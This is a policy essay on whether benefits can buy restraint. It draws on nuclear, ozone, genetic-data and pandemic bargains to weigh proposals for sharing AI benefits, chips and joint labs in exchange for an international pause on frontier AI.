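In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had agreed to provide in 1956. The United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India extracted the plutonium by a method that American scientists had made public. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked whether it did. India described the test as a peaceful explosion and denied breaking its promise.

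Canada thought it was sharing a benefit, but the reactor changed relative power. Canada had also given up its leverage, because it could stop further cooperation but could not take back the reactor. Similarly, an AI provider can cut off another country's access to a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but it cannot take back a copy it has handed over.

India's test is only one case, and research on whether sharing civilian nuclear technology usually spreads weapons is mixed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes rarely went on to build the bomb, partly because others were more likely to detect the attempt and could punish it by cutting off supplies. Both findings can be true, because shared technology makes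 a state more able to build a weapon but also gives it more to lose if it tries.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors. The Soviet Union collapsed without delivering any. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

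In July 1993 the United States said it was prepared to support replacing North Korea's reactors with light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, along with two larger reactors under construction. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003 and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running. The United States also promised to relax trade restrictions and move towards normal relations.

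Serious threats accompanied the offer. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States began seeking United Nations sanctions, and the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon. The crisis eased in June, when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and Kim Il Sung agreed to a freeze.

The benefits soon fell behind schedule. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and the oil often arrived late. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the consortium then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was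 leaving the NPT, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Supporters of the Agreed Framework tend to blame late deliveries for its collapse, while critics blame North Korea's cheating. The order of events does not settle the matter, because the project was already behind schedule when the enrichment effort grew in the late 1990s. But the deal's structure made trust harder. North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until the new reactors were nearly ready, and the consortium did not have to deliver the reactors' key nuclear parts until inspectors had accounted for the old plutonium. The steps each side cared about most were years away, so every delay gave both more reason to doubt that the promised gain would arrive.

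Even so, the freeze on plutonium production lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. The oil may have helped because it came in instalments that either side could stop. In Zartman's terms, the freeze was an agreeing formula rather than a resolving one.

### Ukraine's disarmament

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine promised in 1992 to join the NPT without nuclear weapons, but its parliament wanted compensation and protection against Russia. The United States first offered money for dismantling the weapons in 1992, and Ukraine joined the treaty in December 1994.

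Under a January 1994 deal with the United States and Russia, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations to compensate for the uranium in the warheads it gave up. Russia also forgave some of Ukraine's energy debts, and the United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

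Ukraine was under great pressure to agree to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Its economy was collapsing, it depended on Russian energy, and Washington made closer relations conditional on disarmament. Ukraine was also conceding less than a working arsenal, because Moscow held the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons.

The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Fuel had arrived in stages as they left, so either side could have stopped if the other failed to deliver. But the promise to respect Ukraine's borders mattered most after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and the memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine. Fearon described this kind of commitment problem, and an AI treaty would face it too if a state had to give up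 its chips or models permanently in exchange for a promise about how a stronger state would behave later.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 is the most successful of these bargains. Governments agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The treaty's members tied benefits and penalties together more closely than the nuclear negotiators did.

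The leading CFC producers, which faced a common danger and had a fairly cheap way to avoid it, joined without being paid. Talks on limiting CFCs began in 1981 but moved slowly, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The United States wanted to restrict particular uses, starting with aerosols, while the European Community preferred limiting production capacity. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth more than a hundred times its cost.

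China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They had 35 percent of the world's people but used only a small share of its CFCs, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of help. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to this lenient schedule. These countries could therefore ruin the treaty by developing normally, which put them in a strong position to ask for money.

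China proposed a fund in 1989. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, members created it in London in June 1990, at a meeting that China and India attended as non-members. The Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs developing countries face because they have to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, chiefly China and India. Members also strengthened the rules on transferring substitute technologies. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

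The treaty also limited trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from them, and later restrictions covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Another rule gave exporters a reason to recruit their customers into the treaty. A country's consumption was normally counted as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country with a consumption limit of 100 tons that produced 130 and exported 30 to a non-member would have been within its limit before 1993. Afterwards its consumption would have counted as 130, so it would have had to cut production, sell to a member instead or persuade its customer to join.

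The fund lowered the cost of the concession, while the trade limits made staying out more painful. Under the acceptance condition, with a loss aversion of 1.955 and the same assumed costs as before, a government in a verified joint AI pause needs a gain of about 19.6 to sign. The gain needed falls to about 7.3 if a fund reliably pays half the cost of the government's concession, reducing C from 10 to 5, and to about 9.8 if exclusion from trade instead raises the cost of staying out from 2 to 6. With both measures, any positive gain is enough. Trade limits can thus replace some of the pain that a pause removes, provided that the members control something outsiders need.

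The measures also reinforced each other. Each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with, so the penalty for staying out grew. Without the fund, China and India might have led a group of developing countries that kept trading CFCs among themselves, and the penalty would have been much weaker.

Experts disagree about whether the sanctions or the payments deserve more credit. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, emphasises credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. Pfluger thinks the payments were the main reason China and India joined, though the threat of sanctions also mattered. The timing partly supports Pfluger, because the 1987 treaty already provided for trade limits and both countries still refused to join until there was a fund. But several of the limits took effect only between 1990 and 1993, so the threat was growing while the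 offer improved. The limits alone had not persuaded the two countries by 1990, but nobody can tell whether the fund would have persuaded them without the limits.

China and India also wanted different things. Chinese exporters wanted to keep their foreign markets, and China's weak environmental agency gained staff, training and authority by running the fund's projects. The offer thus created supporters inside the government, much like the central coalition in Pruitt's theory. In India, about two-thirds of the users were small or informal businesses that officials could hardly identify, let alone convert. Indian officials also feared depending on foreign companies for the substitutes, so they cared a great deal about getting the technology itself, which those companies were reluctant to give up.

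Developing countries had until 2010 to end CFC production, and the ozone layer over most of the world should recover by about 2040. Some producers cheated, and scientists detected it in air samples taken far from the factories. Emissions of one banned CFC had risen after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Those emissions fell again by 2019, after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so an AI treaty would need more intrusive monitoring.

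Pfluger doubts that negotiators can copy the treaty for problems that lack clear, affordable payments and a credible threat of sanctions. Substitutes were also important, because they let China give up a chemical and keep its refrigerators. An AI treaty would be similarly attractive if governments mostly wanted medical advances or economic growth that safer systems could provide, but much less attractive if they wanted more powerful AI than their rivals.

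### Voluntary payments for genetic data

Companies can download the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes for free from public databases and use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. Many countries rich in wildlife want a share of the profits. In December 2022 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, agreed in principle to create a system for sharing them. They adopted the rules on 1 November 2024, and the resulting Cali Fund began operating in February 2025.

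Under the rules, large companies that use these data should pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. A drug company with $2 billion in profit and $10 billion in revenue would pay either $20 million or $10 million. But the rates are indicative and payment is voluntary. The countries where the species live leave the data open, so they give up control over access.

By 20 October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Three companies had paid, and the largest contribution was $5,000. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. The fund's designers had said it might raise a billion dollars a year, and its total receipts were less than 0.001 percent of that.

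The most likely explanation is that companies get the data whether they pay or not. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. No country had passed a law to encourage payment. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money and whether a country could charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's international federation argues that the system is based on mistaken assumptions about how its members use genetic data. Some of these complaints may be fair, but companies that lose nothing by staying out have little reason to help improve the terms.

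Governments discussed the fund again in October 2026 at the COP17 conference in Yerevan, where they approved all the major texts (Carbon Brief, *COP17*, 2026). The conference president's draft decision on genetic data (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*) kept the indicative rates and proposed a working group to develop the system before the next conference in 2028. It would have allowed some early spending if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. The draft also supported annual certificates for companies that pay. If national laws required such a certificate to sell certain products, companies would have a real reason to contribute.

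The Cali Fund is a weaker parallel for AI than the ozone treaty because it does not require anyone to stop using a dangerous technology. But it shows that governments can agree on a percentage of profits to be shared and still collect almost nothing if the companies that earn the profits are not obliged to pay.

### Pathogens and vaccines

A similar dispute is holding up the Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments decided to negotiate an agreement in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and adopted its main text in May 2025, but they left the central exchange to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

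Countries missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. When WHO (2026) announced an extension, it explained that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without the annex. After two more weeks of talks in November, the co-chair, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Countries now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

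The main dispute is over how firmly to tie the benefits to access. In February 2026 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objected that the draft required countries to share pathogens but left benefit-sharing voluntary. Its *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) complained that governments would not have to make manufacturers sign contracts, or enforce the contracts that manufacturers did sign. Algeria, speaking for the African countries in November, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African proposal, under which pathogen samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers could get access only by accepting the terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

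Some negotiators reply that manufacturers may be able to obtain the sequences anyway. If so, the threat to withhold them is weak. Pakistan answered that finding data somewhere is different from getting them promptly, lawfully and with a record of where they came from. That is true, but a company in the middle of a pandemic might accept data that don't meet all those conditions.

An older agreement on influenza suggests that conditional access can work. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed that manufacturers using its influenza network would together pay $28 million a year towards the network's costs. Those receiving samples would also sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic. Manufacturers have paid most of what they owed. Like the Cali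 Fund, this system charges companies for using biological resources, but WHO members could withhold the samples.

The pandemic talks also resemble negotiations during a pause. Governments started them while COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, but had not agreed on a text when the WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023. The talks continued without that pressure, and governments adopted the main agreement two years later. But the annex, which was the hardest bargain, remained unfinished in late 2026, as Zartman would expect. The United States, which has many of the largest drug companies, left the WHO in January 2026, so even a finished annex would not bind its government.

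### How often benefits worked alone

| Bargain | What was offered | What was given up | Time from offer to agreement | Accompanying penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civilian nuclear technology | Nuclear weapons | About 14 years | Sanctions and pressure on American allies | About 190 members; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
| Agreed Framework | Two reactors and fuel oil | Plutonium production | 15 months | Threats of sanctions and bombing | Eight-year freeze, then collapse |
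| Ukraine | Fuel, money, debt relief and assurances | About 1,900 long-range warheads | About 2 years | Isolation from the West | Disarmed by 1996; Russia broke its assurances |
| Ozone treaty, China and India | Costs of switching, and technology | CFCs | 2 to 3 years | Trade limits | Both joined |
| Cali Fund | A share of company profits | Control over genetic data | About 2 years | None | $7,085 collected |
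| Pandemic annex | Vaccines, drugs and tests | Control over pathogens | Unfinished | None agreed | Aimed at May 2027 |

Benefits alone did not produce lasting restraint in any of these cases. In all four cases where states gave up a weapon or a chemical, threats or penalties accompanied the offer. Of the two without penalties, the Cali Fund has so far raised very little money and the other still has an unfinished annex. Six cases cannot show that penalties are always necessary, and governments may have attached them to the problems they took most seriously. Stricter conditions might have helped the Cali Fund even without a penalty.

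China and India joined the ozone treaty only once it had a fund, which supports Zartman's view that negotiations need an attractive prospect to conclude. There is less evidence that such prospects brought states to the talks in the first place. Danger or pressure came first in the nuclear and ozone cases, and a pandemic was under way when governments began to negotiate the WHO agreement. The genetic-data talks are the exception, as they began over a share of the profits and without a painful deadlock. They produced an agreement, but its terms for companies were all voluntary.

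Benefits mostly brought in weaker states or later joiners. The superpowers backed the NPT, and the big CFC producers backed the ozone treaty, because they feared a common danger. No payment persuaded the leading rivals to restrain each other in either case. An AI treaty would require more of the United States and China than the NPT required of the superpowers, and neither country has an obvious substitute for frontier AI. The precedents suggest that benefits are more likely to bring in the countries that supply chips, or those where developers might otherwise move to escape the limits.

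## Proposals to share AI's benefits in exchange for restraint

Researchers have proposed several ways to trade AI's benefits for restraint, often with the nuclear bargains in mind. These benefits are hard to make conditional on joining an agreement and complying with it, because people can easily copy software and the free alternatives to the best models improve every few months.

### What the United States could offer

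The 2024 essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* sorts the benefits that the United States could share into four groups:

- Money and resources include aid to governments or directly to their citizens, energy, infrastructure, disaster insurance and stakes in funds that profit from AI.
- AI access means the use of advanced models that ordinary customers cannot buy, or of the computing power to run them.
- Security benefits include military protection, help against terrorism, and technology that favours defence, such as better safeguards against biological weapons. A verifiable promise not to build AI with certain offensive abilities also belongs here.
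- Seats at the table range from a say in how developers test new models to a vote on whether to build or release them.

Access is the easiest of these to adjust. A provider could share a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a general model that is one to three generations old. It could filter the answers, monitor the users, slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. It could also rent out chips for running existing models but not for training new ones. The most important choice is whether to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the provider could not take them back, just as Canada could not take back the reactor it had supplied to India.

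The essay suggests two uses for such offers. The United States could reward states for joining a coalition on AI safety, or it could use benefits to protect its own lead, so that it could slow down for safety work without being overtaken. Under the second plan, China might receive defensive AI tools in return for stopping its most dangerous projects and not stealing American models. Taiwan might receive money and stronger protection for keeping the United States supplied with chips.

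### Why a rival may ask for power

China would have good reason to refuse that second plan if it shared benefits but not power. If China stopped its own programme in exchange for ordinary benefits, the United States could later break the deal and keep sole control of a decisive technology. The essay warns that China might prefer to attack American data centres before that happened. Decision rights, or technology that China could keep, would protect it better than money, although a very large payment that the giver could not take back would also be a form of power-sharing.

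The acceptance condition shows roughly how much larger the gain must be when one side is asked to stop alone. In the earlier example, the race and a mutual stop each bring a loss of 10, so any positive gain is enough. Suppose instead that stopping alone brings China a loss of 20, because its rival keeps advancing. With loss aversion at 1.955, the gain must then exceed 24.4 if China thinks delivery is 80 percent likely, and 48.9 if it thinks delivery is 40 percent likely.

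Power-sharing could give China more to gain and more confidence that it would receive it, since a government with a veto or its own copy of a technology depends less on American goodwill. But it would also shrink the lead that the United States was trying to protect. An American government that wants China to stop so that America can stay ahead is therefore unlikely to offer the power-sharing that might persuade China.

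### Four proposals

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep chips and dangerous models away from states outside the coalition.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) survey ways to share AI's benefits in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Governments or companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. One way to share proceeds is the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold.

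*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, starts from the needs of the Global Majority, the mostly poorer countries where most people live. It combines redistribution, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances, possibly for decades, while keeping current AI applications available.

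| Proposal | What it offers | To whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Subsidised models, computing power for running them, training and cash | Members, especially poorer ones | Regulate frontier AI and help enforce controls on outsiders |
| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or proceeds | Mainly low- and middle-income countries, possibly rivals | Depends on the purpose; could include joining a safety agreement |
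| Adan and colleagues | Redistributed gains, technology and training | Global Majority states | Safety, including non-proliferation |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing AI, a supply of chips, and vetoes for two members | All members; vetoes for the United States and China | Stop large training runs and the most dangerous research, and accept inspection |

O'Keefe's coalition would not pause AI, because its members could keep developing frontier systems that met the safety standards. Its leverage comes from the threat of exclusion. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to both chips and models. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but accepts that the coalition would be much weaker if China stayed out and built an independent chip industry. The threat is therefore most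 effective against the countries that are least important in the AI race.

The draft treaty includes China from the start. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Members can normally sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders.

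Scher and colleagues call the right to own, make and use chips a positive incentive to join. But most states can already buy and use chips, so for them joining is mainly a way to avoid losing that access. In the acceptance condition, this incentive makes staying out less attractive, much as the trade limits in the ozone treaty did. Under the draft, however, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. A country that only wants to use AI would therefore lose little by staying out unless members blocked such rentals, which the draft allows but does not require.

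In a later essay, MIRI's governance team adds more conventional benefits, including use of the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and technical and financial help for poorer members. The team pairs these benefits with bans on importing outsiders' AI services, sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage of forbidden projects.

### What access is worth to China

Access to American AI models may matter less to China because it has good models of its own. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main models there in January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. But the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also describes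 open-weight models catching up within a few months.

To see what this lead is worth, suppose using the best public model is worth 100 a year to China, and a year of progress makes the best model 40 percent more valuable. A model three months behind is worth about 92, so access to the American one adds about 8. With a six-month gap, it would add about 15. China would also have to send sensitive questions to American servers and accept that the service could stop at any time, so its government might value access at less than either figure.

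Access would matter more in some areas than the average gap suggests. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Raschka's comparison also covers only public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Access to those could be very valuable to China, but for the same reason it would be power-sharing, which the United States would be reluctant to offer.

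If the United States paused alone, China would catch up and would then gain nothing from access. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that catching up might take about six months. A joint pause would preserve the gap, so access would keep its modest value for as long as the pause lasted.

Chips would probably be a stronger offer. China is trying to reproduce each step of the advanced chip supply chain, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. Under the draft treaty, China could normally buy AI chips from other members, which would presumably end most American restrictions on selling them. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both governments. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so China's need for new ones would give it a continuing reason to comply. But China would have more computing power if the treaty collapsed.

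The treaty would benefit China most by stopping the United States too and by giving China an equal veto over how the treaty works. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. If China fears losing the race, these terms could be worth more to it than any gift. But they give the United States little beyond safety, so an American government would accept them only if it was very worried about superintelligence or no longer expected to win.

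### A state with no frontier developer

A country that has never trained a frontier model gives up much less. It might have to accept inspections of a few data centres, refuse to host developers who want to escape the limits, and give up the option of building frontier models later. But it also has less reason to join. If the large powers stop racing, it becomes safer whether or not it signs, so the danger of the race doesn't affect its decision. If it gives up 1 unit of value by joining and thinks a promised benefit is 80 percent likely to arrive, a gain of about 2.4 units is enough.

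Model access may still be a poor way to provide that gain, because any state with suitable hardware can use an open-weight model close to the frontier without signing a treaty. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this wide availability among the benefits of openness, because it spreads the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few countries and companies.

Poorer countries often lack the means to use AI models. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. In January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Electricity, internet connections and computing power could therefore be worth more to these countries than a better model. A treaty body could supply computing power year by year, on condition that a country keeps to the agreement,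 but it could hardly take back a fibre-optic cable.

Wealthier states without a leading developer may want different things. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips, so they could ask for compensation for lost sales or, in Taiwan's case, for protection. The Gulf states have the money to build large data centres. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends offering other countries useful AI applications to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, recommends using chips as leverage to make deals with states that are not firmly aligned with the United States or China. Both address American competition with China, but a treaty coalition could use the same offers to stop these states from becoming refuges for developers.

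### Making the promises believable

Countries offered a share of AI's benefits have reason to doubt the promise. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the long-standing United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Losing a benefit can also leave a country worse off than never having received it, because the country may have rebuilt its public services around a foreign AI model.

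*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several remedies, including outside inspection and building a record of keeping smaller promises first. The parties could also divide the exchange into stages. If a deal worth 100 to each side has ten equal steps, a government that delivers first and is then cheated loses 10 instead of 100. In the essay's example, China would halt its programme without dismantling it, and could restart if the United States broke its word. This protects China but leaves the United States facing a rival that could resume quickly.

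Another option is escrow, in which each side deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it cheats. If a government would gain 20 by breaking the agreement but lose a deposit worth 30, it does better to comply.

Revocable access protects the provider in a similar way. O'Keefe worries that a state could leave the coalition and keep the shared chips or model weights, and wants benefits that would survive such a defection without helping the defector. But the easier it is for a provider to withdraw a benefit, the less the recipient can rely on it. Joint control might address this problem. The draft treaty allows for on-chip mechanisms that its executive council, initially the United States and China, could use to disable the chips. The council acts only by consensus, so neither government could use it to punish the other unfairly. But a cheater could also veto its own punishment,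 and the other side would then have to rely on measures such as sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls secure against determined states would take two to five years to develop.

All these devices could fail if one state gained a decisive lead. If superintelligence were worth 1,000 to a government, a deposit of 30 would not stop it from cheating, and once it had superintelligence it might take the deposit back. *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that other states may refuse good deals merely because they believe such a lead is possible, and it offers no solution to this version of the commitment problem.

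A mutual halt reduces this problem because it has to be enforceable only while the parties are still roughly equal. Inspectors can check today whether a state is training a forbidden model, but nobody could force the owner of a superintelligence to share its proceeds. A party could still pull ahead by preparing in secret or by withdrawing with its chips intact. The draft requires a departing state to help neutralise its large clusters over twelve months, but a state leaving to race would have a strong incentive to refuse.

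### The danger of sharing too much

Sharing advanced models can spread the capabilities a treaty is meant to contain. A model that helps researchers design vaccines might also help someone make a biological weapon. Dennis and colleagues also point to work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggesting that some technology sharing could intensify a race. A state that is far behind may not bother to compete, but it may decide it has a chance if sharing narrows the gap.

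Providers can reduce these risks by sharing narrow models, monitoring use or offering older systems. But open-weight models make older systems nearly worthless as an incentive. By Raschka's measure, a public closed model more than about three months old is no better than one anyone can download. *Sharing the AI Windfall* predicted that older models would stay attractive if governments kept the newest ones from the public. That could still happen, but only if open-weight developers fell further behind.

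Narrow defensive tools look more promising, because the provider may benefit when the recipient uses them. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space. AI that detects disease outbreaks could also benefit both countries, since an epidemic stopped in one does not reach the other. The gains may be too small to persuade China to give up frontier development, but they would add to a larger package at little risk.

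### The objection from poorer countries

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit-sharing is becoming another form of rivalry between the United States and China. Each power offers AI to win allies, and poorer countries have to choose between suppliers. These offers may help poorer countries in the short run, but they could also concentrate power further and leave those countries unable to develop AI for their own purposes. Wiaterek and Snoeij later helped write the Oxford framework, which puts these countries' needs first.

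Sharing can also become coercive. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Dennis and colleagues describe this danger, and it applies to the draft treaty, which would deny chips to outsiders and count access to chips as a benefit of joining. The treaty's defenders could reply that the limits protect everyone from extinction, including people in countries that never trained a model. That is a good argument for the limits, but not for giving only two governments control over them.

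A purely strategic approach also directs benefits to states that could cause trouble. A country with a large data centre can demand more than one whose people have no electricity, which gives governments a reason to build data centres before they negotiate. A fixed payment to every poorer member would remove that incentive, but it would also pay many countries whose participation made little difference to the race.

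Excluded countries have called for a larger role. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the growing number of international AI events marginalises many developing countries' priorities, and treats India's February 2026 summit as a better model. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) asks the G7 group of rich democracies to treat these countries as partners and invest in their capacity. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain on behalf of others, because American AI companies badly want access to its large market. O'Keefe agrees that recipients should take the lead in deciding which benefits they want. This would probably also make the offers better incentives, since Washington and Beijing cannot easily guess whether a government would prefer cash, computing power or help adapting models to local languages.

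### What could still flow during a pause

A pause would remove or delay some of the most attractive benefits. There would be no new generation of models to share access to, and the enormous profits that the Windfall Clause would redistribute might not appear for decades. Suppose a government expects $100 billion from such profits in 20 years and discounts future money by 5 percent a year. The promise is worth about $38 billion today, or about $15 billion if the government sees only a 40 percent chance of being paid. AI companies could share some current revenue instead, but Dennis and colleagues note reports that some leading developers were operating at a loss.

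Existing AI technology could continue to spread during a pause in development. The draft treaty permits medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific uses, and it allows exceptions to the training limit for activities such as self-driving cars. Members could keep making chips to run existing models. Hospitals and businesses have used only part of what these models can do, so a pause need not stop the economic gains. Money, security guarantees and votes in a treaty body could also continue, since none depends on new models.

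Even existing models may not remain safe to share. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if models became able to automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used them. Today's models are far more capable, and a country that received enough computing power to run thousands of copies might use them for forbidden research. Treaty members would have to monitor use more closely, which would make the models and the chips less attractive as rewards.

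Knowledge of how to make AI safe would become more valuable during a pause. Scher and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have built a record of success over several years, so every government that hoped to resume development would want that research to succeed.

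## Joint research projects and shared safety knowledge

Governments could include research in an AI bargain in two ways. Rival states could run a joint project, building or studying advanced AI together and sharing the results. Or they could keep their own laboratories and exchange safety knowledge, meaning methods, standards and data that help prevent accidents and misuse. A joint project that built frontier systems would be power-sharing, because every participant would learn how to build them. Exchanging safety knowledge is closer to benefit-sharing, and governments can agree to it more easily, but it is harder to use as a reward.

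### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Many proposals take their name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted generous funding for basic research, scientists from many disciplines, and results the whole world could use. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues distinguish two versions. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most capable models, while a "CERN for AI for Good" would work on public goods such as clean energy and medical research. Either could spread the cost of a large computing cluster over many countries. Sastry and colleagues also think frontier development may be easier to keep safe and secure in one institution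 than in many.

CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, so its members have little to divide. A joint AI laboratory that produces public goods could do the same, but a frontier laboratory could hardly publish its models, because states that had accepted no limits could then use them. It would have to keep secrets from outsiders and decide which members could copy the models, run them and put them to military use.

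One way to simplify those decisions is to admit only allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) discusses four possible institutions for frontier AI, including an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Because it excludes rivals, such a partnership would avoid handing them technology, but it would also offer China nothing and might make China race harder. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI.

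The United States proposed a similar monopoly for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and stop its own programme before the United States gave up its bombs, and it refused. A trailing state could object to an AI monopoly for the same reason if the leading state kept its models and chips until the last stage.

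In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the most direct proposal for the two main rivals, which is to merge a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investments into the merged laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a state that can run only a few copies.

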